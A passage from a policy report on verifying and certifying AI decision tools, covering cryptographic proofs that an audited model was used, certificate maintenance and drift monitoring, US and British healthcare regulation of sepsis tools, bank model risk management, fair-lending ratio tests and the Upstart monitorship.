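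FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, but companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Sable's version of one model picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The proof therefore shows that the certified model is in use only if the auditor tests the whole-number version and the provider serves it.

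Song's system avoids this by checking random samples of the calculations the ordinary model performed. At its default settings, though, a provider could skip almost half the computation for every answer and still pass. Anchuri and colleagues also check samples, in milliseconds instead of minutes, but their method exposes parts of the model. It is designed to catch a substitute that behaves very differently, so it might miss a new version with slightly more bias against one group.

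In September 2026, before FlashProve came out, *Beyond Training* (2026) classed zero-knowledge proofs of AI outputs as still needing research and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. FlashProve shows that proofs for very large models are feasible, but they take 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time, so few companies will prove every reply. Proving a random one in 1,000 replies would add only roughly 7% to 10% to the computing bill. If a provider had used the wrong model for a tenth of its replies, and each check covered a whole reply, 30 random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching it. The customer would have to choose which replies to check after receiving them.

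Proving a test score takes longer, because a test has many questions. Liang and colleagues' figures are for a single 512-token sequence, so a test of 1,000 such sequences on their largest model might take about 36 hours. They got their figures by adding up timings of separate operations on artificial data, so a complete run could be slower. Their method can also prove a fairness gap by comparing the model's average error on two groups of people.

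### A refused loan

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 8%, and its model gives one applicant a figure of 9.1%. The lender could prove that the audited model produced this refusal as follows:

1. Before the audit, the lender publishes a fingerprint that covers the weights, the data-preparation code and the 8% cut-off.
2. The auditor chooses the test cases, runs the test and signs a report that includes the fingerprint.
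3. On refusing the applicant, the lender issues a receipt with the applicant's data, the 9.1% figure and the model's fingerprint. It also adds a hash of the receipt to a public log.
4. If the applicant challenges the decision, the lender supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model turns the data on the receipt into 9.1%.
5. The applicant's adviser checks the proof, compares the fingerprint with the one in the audit report, and confirms that the certificate was valid on the day of the refusal.

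Without the receipt, a lender that had used an unaudited model could later change the applicant's recorded income until the audited model also refused the loan.

Even with a receipt, the lender could make decisions with an unaudited model and run the audited one only when somebody complained. The proof would fail only where the two models gave different answers. If they disagreed on 5% of refusals, a regulator that demanded proofs for 60 random refusals would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the lender couldn't prove. The receipt should contain the exact score to make evasion harder, since two models rarely agree to several decimal places.

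A delay of a few minutes hardly matters for a loan decision. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) targets such decisions and projects that a proof would take about 14 minutes on a GPU for the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. Many lenders instead use collections of decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) is about proving that a developer trained XGBoost, a popular model of this type, as claimed.

Most lenders could do without the zero-knowledge proof. A regulator or auditor who is allowed to hold a copy of the model can check its fingerprint, enter the data from the receipt and see whether the result is 9.1%. This takes seconds and needs no new cryptography. The proof is worth using when nobody outside the company is allowed to see the weights, or when applicants have no reason to trust the regulator or auditor who can.

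The refusal could be wrong even if every proof in this example were valid. If the lender recorded a monthly income of €4,200 as €2,400, the model would correctly process a false figure. The applicant could spot that mistake if the receipt showed the data, but most applicants couldn't tell if the auditor had tested the model only on people with long credit histories. A proof that two groups have equal average error also doesn't show that the 8% cut-off is fair. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or fitness for use.

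### Keeping a certificate valid

A certificate tied to a fingerprint stops applying when the file changes, which is stricter than the EU's test of substantial modification. It would be wasteful to repeat a full audit after every small correction, so a certifier could set out in advance how much retesting each event requires:

| Event | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| Small change to code, prompt or threshold | It covers the new version once the assessor has rerun a sealed set of test cases |
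| Retrained or replaced model | It doesn't cover the new version until the model passes a full test |
| New source of data, or a new group of patients or borrowers | It doesn't cover the new use until the assessor has tested it |
| Drift alarm | The assessor investigates within 30 days and retests if there is no harmless explanation |
| Serious incident | The certifier suspends it during the investigation |
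| Expiry date | It lapses unless a new audit has been completed |

A drift alarm is necessary because a system can get worse while its fingerprint stays the same. For example, the hospital might start admitting sicker patients, or a laboratory might change the units in its blood results.

A hospital using a sepsis tool that caught 85% of cases in its audit could raise the alarm if the tool catches fewer than 160 of the latest 200 cases, or 80%. If the tool's true sensitivity is still 85%, each check has about a 2% chance of a false alarm. If it has fallen to 75%, the chance of an alarm is about 94%. A hospital with 50 cases a month would need four months to collect 200, so a sudden failure could do a lot of harm before this alarm went off. The hospital should also watch simpler figures every day, such as the number of alerts and the share of records with missing blood results.

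The alarm should trigger an investigation rather than an automatic failure, because measured sensitivity, like the AUC, can fall when alerts prevent sepsis.

Lenders face longer delays, since a borrower may take a year or more to default. For an earlier warning, a lender can compare today's scores with those in the audit. The usual measure is the population stability index, which adds up the following quantity over all score bands:

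(share now − share at audit) × ln(share now ÷ share at audit)

Suppose that 30% of applicants in the audit had low scores, 40% middling and 30% high, and that the shares are now 55%, 30% and 15%. The index is about 0.28. Lenders commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift, so this would trigger an alert. The cause may be harmless, such as an advertising campaign that attracted younger applicants. The index can also miss a real problem. In a recession, the mix of scores may stay the same while borrowers default twice as often. The lender therefore still has to compare predicted and actual defaults when the results come in.

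Certifiers should publish a register of each certificate's status, the fingerprints it covers, its expiry date and the reason for any suspension or withdrawal. If the register is a tamper-evident log, a certifier can't delete a certificate or backdate a withdrawal without being detected. The lender's software could check the register every morning and send applications to human staff if the certificate is no longer valid. A hospital needs a similar fallback, such as the nurses' existing early-warning score, because switching off a sepsis tool without a replacement could harm patients.

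### When the model belongs to another company

The supplier of a hospital's drafting assistant probably rents its language model from another company and adds its own instructions, filters and links to patient records. The supplier can fingerprint only what it added, because it doesn't have the weights. Only the model company can commit to the weights, run them in an enclave or produce a zero-knowledge proof. The hospital usually has no contract with the model company, so it can't demand any of this.

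The supplier therefore has to secure these rights in its own contract. It needs a version of the model that the company won't alter, a published fingerprint of that version, and several months' notice before the company retires it. The company should also promise to report serious faults and to provide attestations or proofs for a random sample of replies. The certificate should list the model company's fingerprint alongside the supplier's, so that a change to either is visible. If a small supplier lacks the bargaining power to get all this, the certifier could issue a shorter certificate or refuse one.

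When the model company announces a retirement, the supplier has to retest the assistant with the replacement before the old version disappears. Collecting new cases could easily take longer than the notice period. It helps if the hospital has kept a sealed set of past cases that neither company has seen, since an assessor can run these through the new version in a day or two and have clinicians score the summaries. But the model company sees every question sent to its service, so each use makes the set a little less secret unless the test runs in an enclave or the company agrees not to keep the data.

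If the model company won't cooperate at all, outsiders can look for signs of substitution in the replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) says such tests should catch substitutions, even when a provider tries to evade them, without accusing honest providers. This is difficult because honest providers also use different settings, which affect the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on legitimate settings shifting all the replies together, while a substitute model writes individual replies that remain unusual for the advertised model. The study tested this on 143,955 responses, using two models with public weights as the advertised models. Outsiders normally can't calculate how unusual a reply is for a closed model, because that requires the model's own probabilities.

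A supplier could avoid much of this dependence by choosing a model with public weights and running it on its own or the hospital's machines. It could then fingerprint the whole system, keep the same version while the certificate lasts, and let the auditor rerun any reply. The supplier would have to fix security flaws itself, and the model might be somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, but a model that stays the same may still be the better choice for drafting discharge summaries.

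## Assuring decision support in healthcare

A supplier can publish a sepsis tool's fingerprint and keep the version fixed without any outsider ever having examined the tool. In the United States, outside examination depends largely on whether the tool is legally a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Otherwise, the hospital may well be the first organisation apart from the supplier to check whether it works.

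### Device or exempt software

In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software from device law if it meets four conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must display or analyse medical information. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that it must support or make recommendations to a health professional, and must let that person review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

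Suppliers apply these conditions themselves and don't need the FDA's agreement before selling. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation.

In 2022 the FDA published guidance that interpreted the exemption narrowly and listed software that alerts staff to sepsis as an example of a device. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of the FDA's conditions had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which is more lenient in two ways that matter for sepsis software.

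The FDA no longer treats "time-critical decision making" as a reason for software to fail the third condition. The National Law Review notes that the agency had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. The agency also no longer plans to regulate software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA doesn't define that phrase.

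A sepsis score could still fail the fourth condition. A nurse who sees only "37 out of 100" can't review the reasoning behind it, and may not have time to. A tool that shows the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood results, along with a published rule for combining them, has a better claim to be exempt. Many products fall in between, and suppliers have a financial reason to decide that theirs are exempt.

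A hospital should therefore ask the supplier to state in writing how it classifies the software and why. Software that is unregulated only because the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules is still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing them without an act of Congress.

### FDA review and planned changes

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers can often support a 510(k) application with old patient records, so the FDA may clear a tool that nobody has tried on a ward. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review instead. Sepsis ImmunoScore did so in 2024 and became the first FDA-authorised AI tool for diagnosing sepsis.

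Device makers normally need a new FDA review before they make a significant change to a product. For AI that the maker retrains often, Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its future changes in the original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts, which for a sepsis tool might look like this:

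| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | The maker will retrain the model up to four times a year on new patients from the same kinds of ward |
| Protocol for making them | Each new version must catch at least 80% of cases in a sealed test set, including 80% of those in cancer patients, or the old version stays in use |
| Assessment of their impact | Retraining could help most patients while making the tool worse for a small group, so the maker reports results for each group |

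The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. A plan like this one would not let the maker extend the tool to children, for example, and a version that failed the test would need a new application before release. The plan resembles the EU's rule that changes foreseen in the original assessment don't require a new one. It also shares that rule's weakness, because the maker runs the later tests itself and the FDA approves the method without seeing the results. A hospital can ask for those results with every update.

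The FDA is also giving makers less general guidance on evidence. On 7 January 2026, the day after it issued the new decision-support guidance, it withdrew a document on the clinical evaluation of software, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports. That document contained three questions: whether the software's output is linked to the patient's condition, whether the software processes its data correctly, and whether the output achieves the intended purpose in the intended patients. A hospital can still ask a supplier these questions.

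### Recalls and clinical evidence

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, or about 6%, had 182 recalls between them. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

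A recall often means a software fix, so these figures don't show that 6% of AI devices were dangerous. Many of the 950 devices had been on sale for only a short time. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because their products have more users to notice faults. The study can't prove that clinical testing would have prevented the recalls, but many problems emerged within months of a review meant to catch them.

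*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), by Windecker, Baj and colleagues, examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. Only 505 of the summaries reported a clinical performance study. Twelve of those studies were randomised trials, and 145 gave results by sex. Some makers may have done tests that the summaries leave out, but a hospital relying on public documents usually couldn't find out. It would know even less about exempt software, which has neither an FDA summary nor an FDA recall record.

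### Buying a tool after the model-card rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs another federal programme, which certifies health-record software whether or not the FDA regulates the tools inside it. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

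Since January 2025, suppliers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, in what is often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, such as who paid for the tool, which data it learned from, and how its developers validated it and would monitor it. The requirement set no minimum standard for performance, so a supplier could comply even if the results it disclosed were poor. But a card describing the training cases for Epic's first model might at least have prompted a hospital to ask how many of those cases doctors had already spotted.

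In October 2026 ONC abolished this requirement, along with one to manage the tools' risks, in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria and dropped only 14, but it still removed the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that suppliers will no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor drift.

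ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Most commenters opposed the change, and some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. That seems right, because a purchasing committee, unlike a nurse answering an alert, has time to read 31 facts. The expected savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, so they don't show what the cards cost.

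The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The supplier knows whether a tool uses these characteristics but will soon have no federal duty to put that information on a card. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 facts into the purchase contract and asking for them again with every update. Hospitals that already have a tool can save its card before 28 December.

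Some states may set their own requirements. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July. A supplier that sells nationally could therefore have to prepare several different disclosures instead of one federal card.

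### The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model

The case of Epic's first sepsis model is still the strongest argument for testing a tool locally. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. External validation means testing a model on data from places or periods that its developers didn't use to build it. The researchers compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

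They counted only scores from before sepsis began, which gave the AUC of 0.63. Including scores from the first three hours afterwards raised the AUC to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. But staff have often started treatment by then.

At an alert threshold that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics in all but 183 of the cases it caught, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped.

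Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. A better threshold might have cut the false alarms or caught more cases, but it couldn't have raised the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The study covered only one hospital system, however, and a model can do better elsewhere.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, used a different definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' orders. The company also advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. The new version did better in the later studies near Boston, at least over a whole hospital stay. Hospitals had been using the first version for about three years when the Michigan results came out. The Michigan study needed only old patient records and some statisticians, so a large hospital could have done it before switching on the alerts.

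### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a device is in use, its maker must report to the FDA any deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve it. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. These rules work best when a device visibly breaks, but staff have no reason to suspect software when it misses a case of sepsis. The rules do not cover exempt tools.

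To find such cases, a hospital could list each month's sepsis patients, mark those the tool missed, and have a clinician check whether an earlier alert would have changed their treatment. It should also record which alerts staff dismissed, and why.

Records of how often human reviewers disagree with an AI can be revealing. Nonalgorithmic describes documents from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the documents through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The gap is more worrying because the AI vendors earn part of their income from savings on refused care.

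On a ward, a dismissed alert is harder to interpret, because nurses tired of false alarms may dismiss a correct one. The hospital has to compare the dismissals with what later happened to the patients.

### The British approach

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates a sepsis tool as a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat patients. British law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Great Britain's main device regulations, which date from 2002, put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers assess their own products. The MHRA has long planned to move many of these products into higher classes. It also accepts devices with a CE marking, so an EU notified body may have assessed a tool that an English hospital uses.

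Since June 2025, the MHRA has required makers of devices already on sale to monitor them more systematically and report serious incidents within 15 days, half the previous limit. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with makers and the National Health Service (NHS) on problems the old rules didn't anticipate, such as how to detect drift. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

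NHS England has separate safety standards for suppliers and for the organisations that use their software. Each side must keep a hazard log and write a safety case, and a suitably trained clinician must oversee the work. An American hospital could copy this arrangement without waiting for a law. Its main weakness is that each side largely approves its own safety case.

### Certificates for hospitals and suppliers

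In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for how hospitals manage AI, called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and education. The programme "does not validate or certify individual products or tools", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

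Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, earned the first certificate in July. According to its announcement, the Joint Commission evaluated its processes for monitoring tools and assessing bias, among other things. The announcement contains no accuracy figure for any tool. A patient can reasonably conclude that somebody at the network is responsible for checking its sepsis alerts, but not that the alerts are good. Researchers also disagree about how much even ordinary hospital accreditation improves patients' outcomes.

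URAC, another American health body, awarded its first three AI accreditations (closer to certificates in ISO/IEC's terms) in August. The recipients, none of them a hospital, were Guidehealth, which sells population-health services; RediMinds, an AI consultancy; and SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

URAC assesses how both developers and users of AI manage it in daily work. The process led RediMinds to write a policy on employees' use of unapproved AI tools and restrict what data they could enter into public chatbots. That should reduce the risk of leaking patients' records, but it has little to do with whether a prediction is right.

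### The Coalition for Health AI and its laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit alliance of technology companies and hospital systems, once planned to test the products themselves. In late 2023, *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, by Shah, Halamka and colleagues, proposed that developers submit their models to laboratories with access to varied patient data. CHAI's leaders and officials from the FDA and ONC were among its authors. The laboratories would report how well each model worked for different groups. A small hospital could then have relied on a test that it couldn't afford to run itself. CHAI hoped to open the first laboratories in 2025.

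Several Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large companies and hospitals in the alliance could end up judging their smaller competitors. The same year, Longhurst, Singh and colleagues argued in *A Call for Artificial Intelligence Implementation Science Centers to Evaluate Clinical Effectiveness* that a laboratory can measure a model's accuracy but not whether it helps patients once staff are using it. Independent funding and governance might have answered the first objection, but only trials in working hospitals could answer the second.

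The plan also depended on support from the Biden administration, and the Trump administration's health officials distanced themselves from CHAI. The national network doesn't seem to have been built. CHAI turned to guidance instead, and its 2026 playbooks give hospitals a framework for earning the Joint Commission's certificate. In July it also launched an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). This work may be useful, but it mostly leaves organisations to test the products they buy.

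In a December 2026 interview, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, still regarded the lack of proof that the industry's tools work as its biggest obstacle, ahead of policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). A month earlier, he had asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy was good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and answered that nobody knows.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a tool that detects a rare condition. In the Michigan study, about 93% of hospital stays did not involve sepsis, so a tool that never gave an alert would have been right about 93% of the time. Epic's model was right only about 80% of the time, but it caught some cases.

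Anderson places some hope in sandboxes, which Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* defines as programmes that let developers try out AI for a limited period under a regulator's oversight. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing AI that helps renew existing prescriptions. A licensed practitioner currently authorises every request. In April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot because it believes renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment.

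The current phase of the pilot could show how often practitioners disagree with the AI. To learn whether the pilot's patients do better, Utah would need to compare them with similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way, and follow both groups long enough to detect harm from a wrong renewal. Without such a comparison, a sandbox would provide experience of using AI but little of the proof Anderson says is missing.

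### What a hospital should ask for

A hospital considering a sepsis tool could ask for the following evidence at each step:

| Step | Evidence to ask for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The supplier's written reasons for calling the tool a device or exempt | Whether the FDA would agree |
| Regulatory review | The FDA summary, any change control plan, and the recall history | How the tool performs on this hospital's wards |
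| Purchase | The 31 model-card facts, raw test counts, and a contractual right to both after each update | Anything the supplier hasn't measured |
| Local validation | Results from a trial with hidden alerts, counting only scores from before treatment | How staff will respond to the alerts |
| Monitoring | Monthly counts of missed cases and dismissed alerts, and a named person who can switch the tool off | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
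| Incidents | A contractual duty on the supplier to report serious faults found at other hospitals | Faults that nobody has noticed |

No certificate available to American hospitals and suppliers shows that the current version of a tool works on a particular hospital's patients. An FDA authorisation comes closest, but it covers only devices, and the evidence may come from patients very different from the hospital's.

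No certificate shows that using the tool reduces deaths, either. The hospital could get some evidence by introducing the alerts on a few randomly chosen wards at a time and comparing them with the wards still waiting. Sepsis deaths are rare enough that most hospitals would need partners to get a clear answer. A small rural hospital may not have the staff for even the basic local test. Such hospitals stood to gain most from CHAI's laboratories. For now, the best substitute may be a group of them sharing a contract and a statistician, and publishing each hospital's results separately.

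## Assuring credit, insurance and other financial decisions

Large banks have departments for testing models, while many small hospitals have nobody who could test a sepsis tool. This work, called model risk management, covers everything from credit scores to forecasts of the bank's own losses. In the United States, it took shape under SR 11-7, guidance that regulators issued in 2011. A bank's own staff do most of the checking, and the results go to government supervisors, not to customers.

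### How a bank checks its own models

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April but kept most of its steps. For a credit model, they might look like this:

| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Model risk staff | An entry with the model's owner, purpose, version and known limits |
| Development evidence | The developers | A statement of purpose, and test results on borrowers and periods left out of the training data |
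| Validation | Experts who didn't build the model | A critique of its design and data, and a comparison with rival models |
| Outcome monitoring | The team using it, with validators reviewing the results | Regular comparisons of predicted and actual defaults |
| Internal audit | The audit department | A judgement on whether the other steps were done properly, without repeating them |
| Examination | Government supervisors | Questions, and sometimes demands for changes |

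Validation is the step most like an audit. Regulators want it to include "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. Without that standing, a validator who finds a serious fault in a profitable model may be unable to delay its launch. Validators usually work for the same bank as the developers, so even a rigorous validation is a first-party assessment.

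Validators monitor outcomes by comparing a model's predictions with what happens. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of 2,000 new borrowers will default, which is 100 people, but 140 do. If the model were right, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times, so the validators have to find out whether the model or the economy has got worse. The comparison covers only people whom the bank approved. To learn about those it rejects, the bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and see how many repay.

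### What is in force in the United States

The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but the new guidance sets no interval. It also allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent and the bank adds safeguards, such as limits on the model's use.

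The larger change is that the guidance now has less force. Banks and their suppliers relied heavily on the 2011 framework, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Under the new framework, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

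The guidance covers conventional AI, including most credit models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, those tools are still subject to the general risk management expectations for all banks. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for them. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. Its main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of failure, not on technical sophistication. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But the framework sets no expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

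Bank examiners are asking more questions about AI while losing some of their power to require changes. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were pressing banks about AI. In August, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC adopted a final rule on when examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank has to address. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap the recent limits on such criticism because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

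State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, may now matter more, especially for small lenders. Their umbrella group published a list of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own version, SS1/23, since May 2024. It covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks must make a senior manager accountable for model risk and have their models independently validated. The American definition of a model covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates, but the British one also includes systems with qualitative output, so it can cover many language-model tools.

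The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed for consultation in November 2025 go further. They cover all financial institutions, including insurers, and explicitly include generative AI and agents. An institution would list its AI systems and rate each by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. The rating would determine how strict the controls on fairness, human oversight and testing had to be. A bank using a language model to summarise loan applications would therefore have to list the model under Singapore's guidelines, while the American guidance on models wouldn't apply to it.

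### Why finance has few public certificates

A bank supervisor has little use for a certificate because it can read a bank's validation reports, question the staff and demand new tests, whereas a hospital looks for one because it can't inspect the supplier. Supervisors are the main users of assurance in this system, and they generally keep their findings about individual banks secret.

Secrecy has some advantages. Validators may write more candidly if customers and competitors won't read their reports, and news of a serious fault could start a run on the bank. But borrowers have to trust that somebody checked the model and that the supervisor cared about the right risks. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, yet a wrongly refused applicant may lose the chance to buy a house when the bank loses only a little profit.

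The information supervisors publish is very general. In late 2025 the OCC reported that some banks were using sophisticated models to improve lending decisions and detect fraud in real time, according to Reg Report's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). Applicants can't learn from such a report whether their own bank's model works.

### Comparing approval rates

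Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 60% of group A but only 45% of group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a common benchmark from American employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. If approvals in group A stayed the same, the lender would need to approve at least 480 people in group B to reach 0.80.

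With only 20 applicants in each group, the same rates would mean 12 and 9 approvals, and chance could easily explain the difference. Testers therefore usually look for a gap that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The ratio can also understate a gap when most people get loans. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of the other, the ratio is 0.84 and the lender passes, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

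Outside mortgage lending, American lenders usually don't record race, so testers estimate it, typically from surnames and addresses. For some small groups, the estimates are too unreliable to allow any testing.

A ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debt. Under the traditional legal test for "disparate impact", the lender must then show that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The model is still unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

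### Searching for a less discriminatory model

To find an alternative, a lender can drop or combine variables, change the model's settings, or train it to reduce the gap as well as its errors. Software can try thousands of versions. Suppose this search produces three candidates, and the lender sets the cut-off so that each approves the same total number of people:

| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | AUC |
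|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 600 | 450 | 0.75 | 0.780 |
| Two variables dropped | 575 | 475 | 0.83 | 0.779 |
| Settings changed | 550 | 500 | 0.91 | 0.774 |
| Trained mainly to close the gap | 530 | 520 | 0.98 | 0.745 |

Here the AUC measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. All three alternatives are slightly less accurate than the current model, which is common because the lender tuned the current model for accuracy alone. The choice between them depends on how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable:

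- If an alternative must score at least 0.780, none qualifies and the lender keeps the ratio of 0.75.
- The lender could measure each difference in AUC directly. Since both models score the same borrowers, much of the luck cancels out and the margin of error is small, perhaps 0.003. The loss of 0.001 could then be chance but the loss of 0.006 couldn't, so the lender would drop the two variables and reach 0.83.
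- The current model's own AUC is less certain. With another sample of borrowers it might have been anywhere from 0.770 to 0.790. If any score in that range is good enough, the model with changed settings qualifies, and the ratio rises to 0.91.
- Some lenders don't rebuild a model until its performance has fallen by 5%. If they apply the same tolerance here, even 0.745 is acceptable.

Statistics can't determine which rule is right, but converting the loss into money helps. If the model with changed settings approved three more loans that defaulted, at a loss of $5,000 each, it would cost the lender about $14 for each of its 1,050 loans. Someone must still decide whether that is a reasonable price for moving 50 approvals from group A to group B. A court could decide in a lawsuit, but American regulators never published a figure, so in practice the lender decides.

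### The Upstart monitorship

The best public record of such a dispute concerns Upstart, an online platform that arranges personal loans from partner banks. Upstart's AI model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early, using information that includes the borrower's education. Other software turns the prediction into an interest rate, and Upstart refuses applicants whose rate is higher than any eligible lender allows.

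In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to ask about its use of education data. In December Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

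Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart paid the costs, up to $1.75 million, but the fee couldn't depend on the findings and Upstart couldn't dismiss the monitor without good cause. The two groups promised not to sue Upstart over its platform during the agreement, unless it refused a recommendation or broke another term. Upstart's critics had helped choose the monitor, which made it harder for the monitor to win favour by being lenient.

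The monitor could get the loan data it needed for its tests. Upstart could withhold source code and other technical secrets unless the monitor considered them reasonably necessary. All the parties could comment on drafts, but the monitor had the final word, except that it couldn't publish Upstart's scores on individual tests.

Upstart had changed its model before the testing began. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and used graduates' incomes instead, adjusted to make minority-serving colleges equal to the rest on average.

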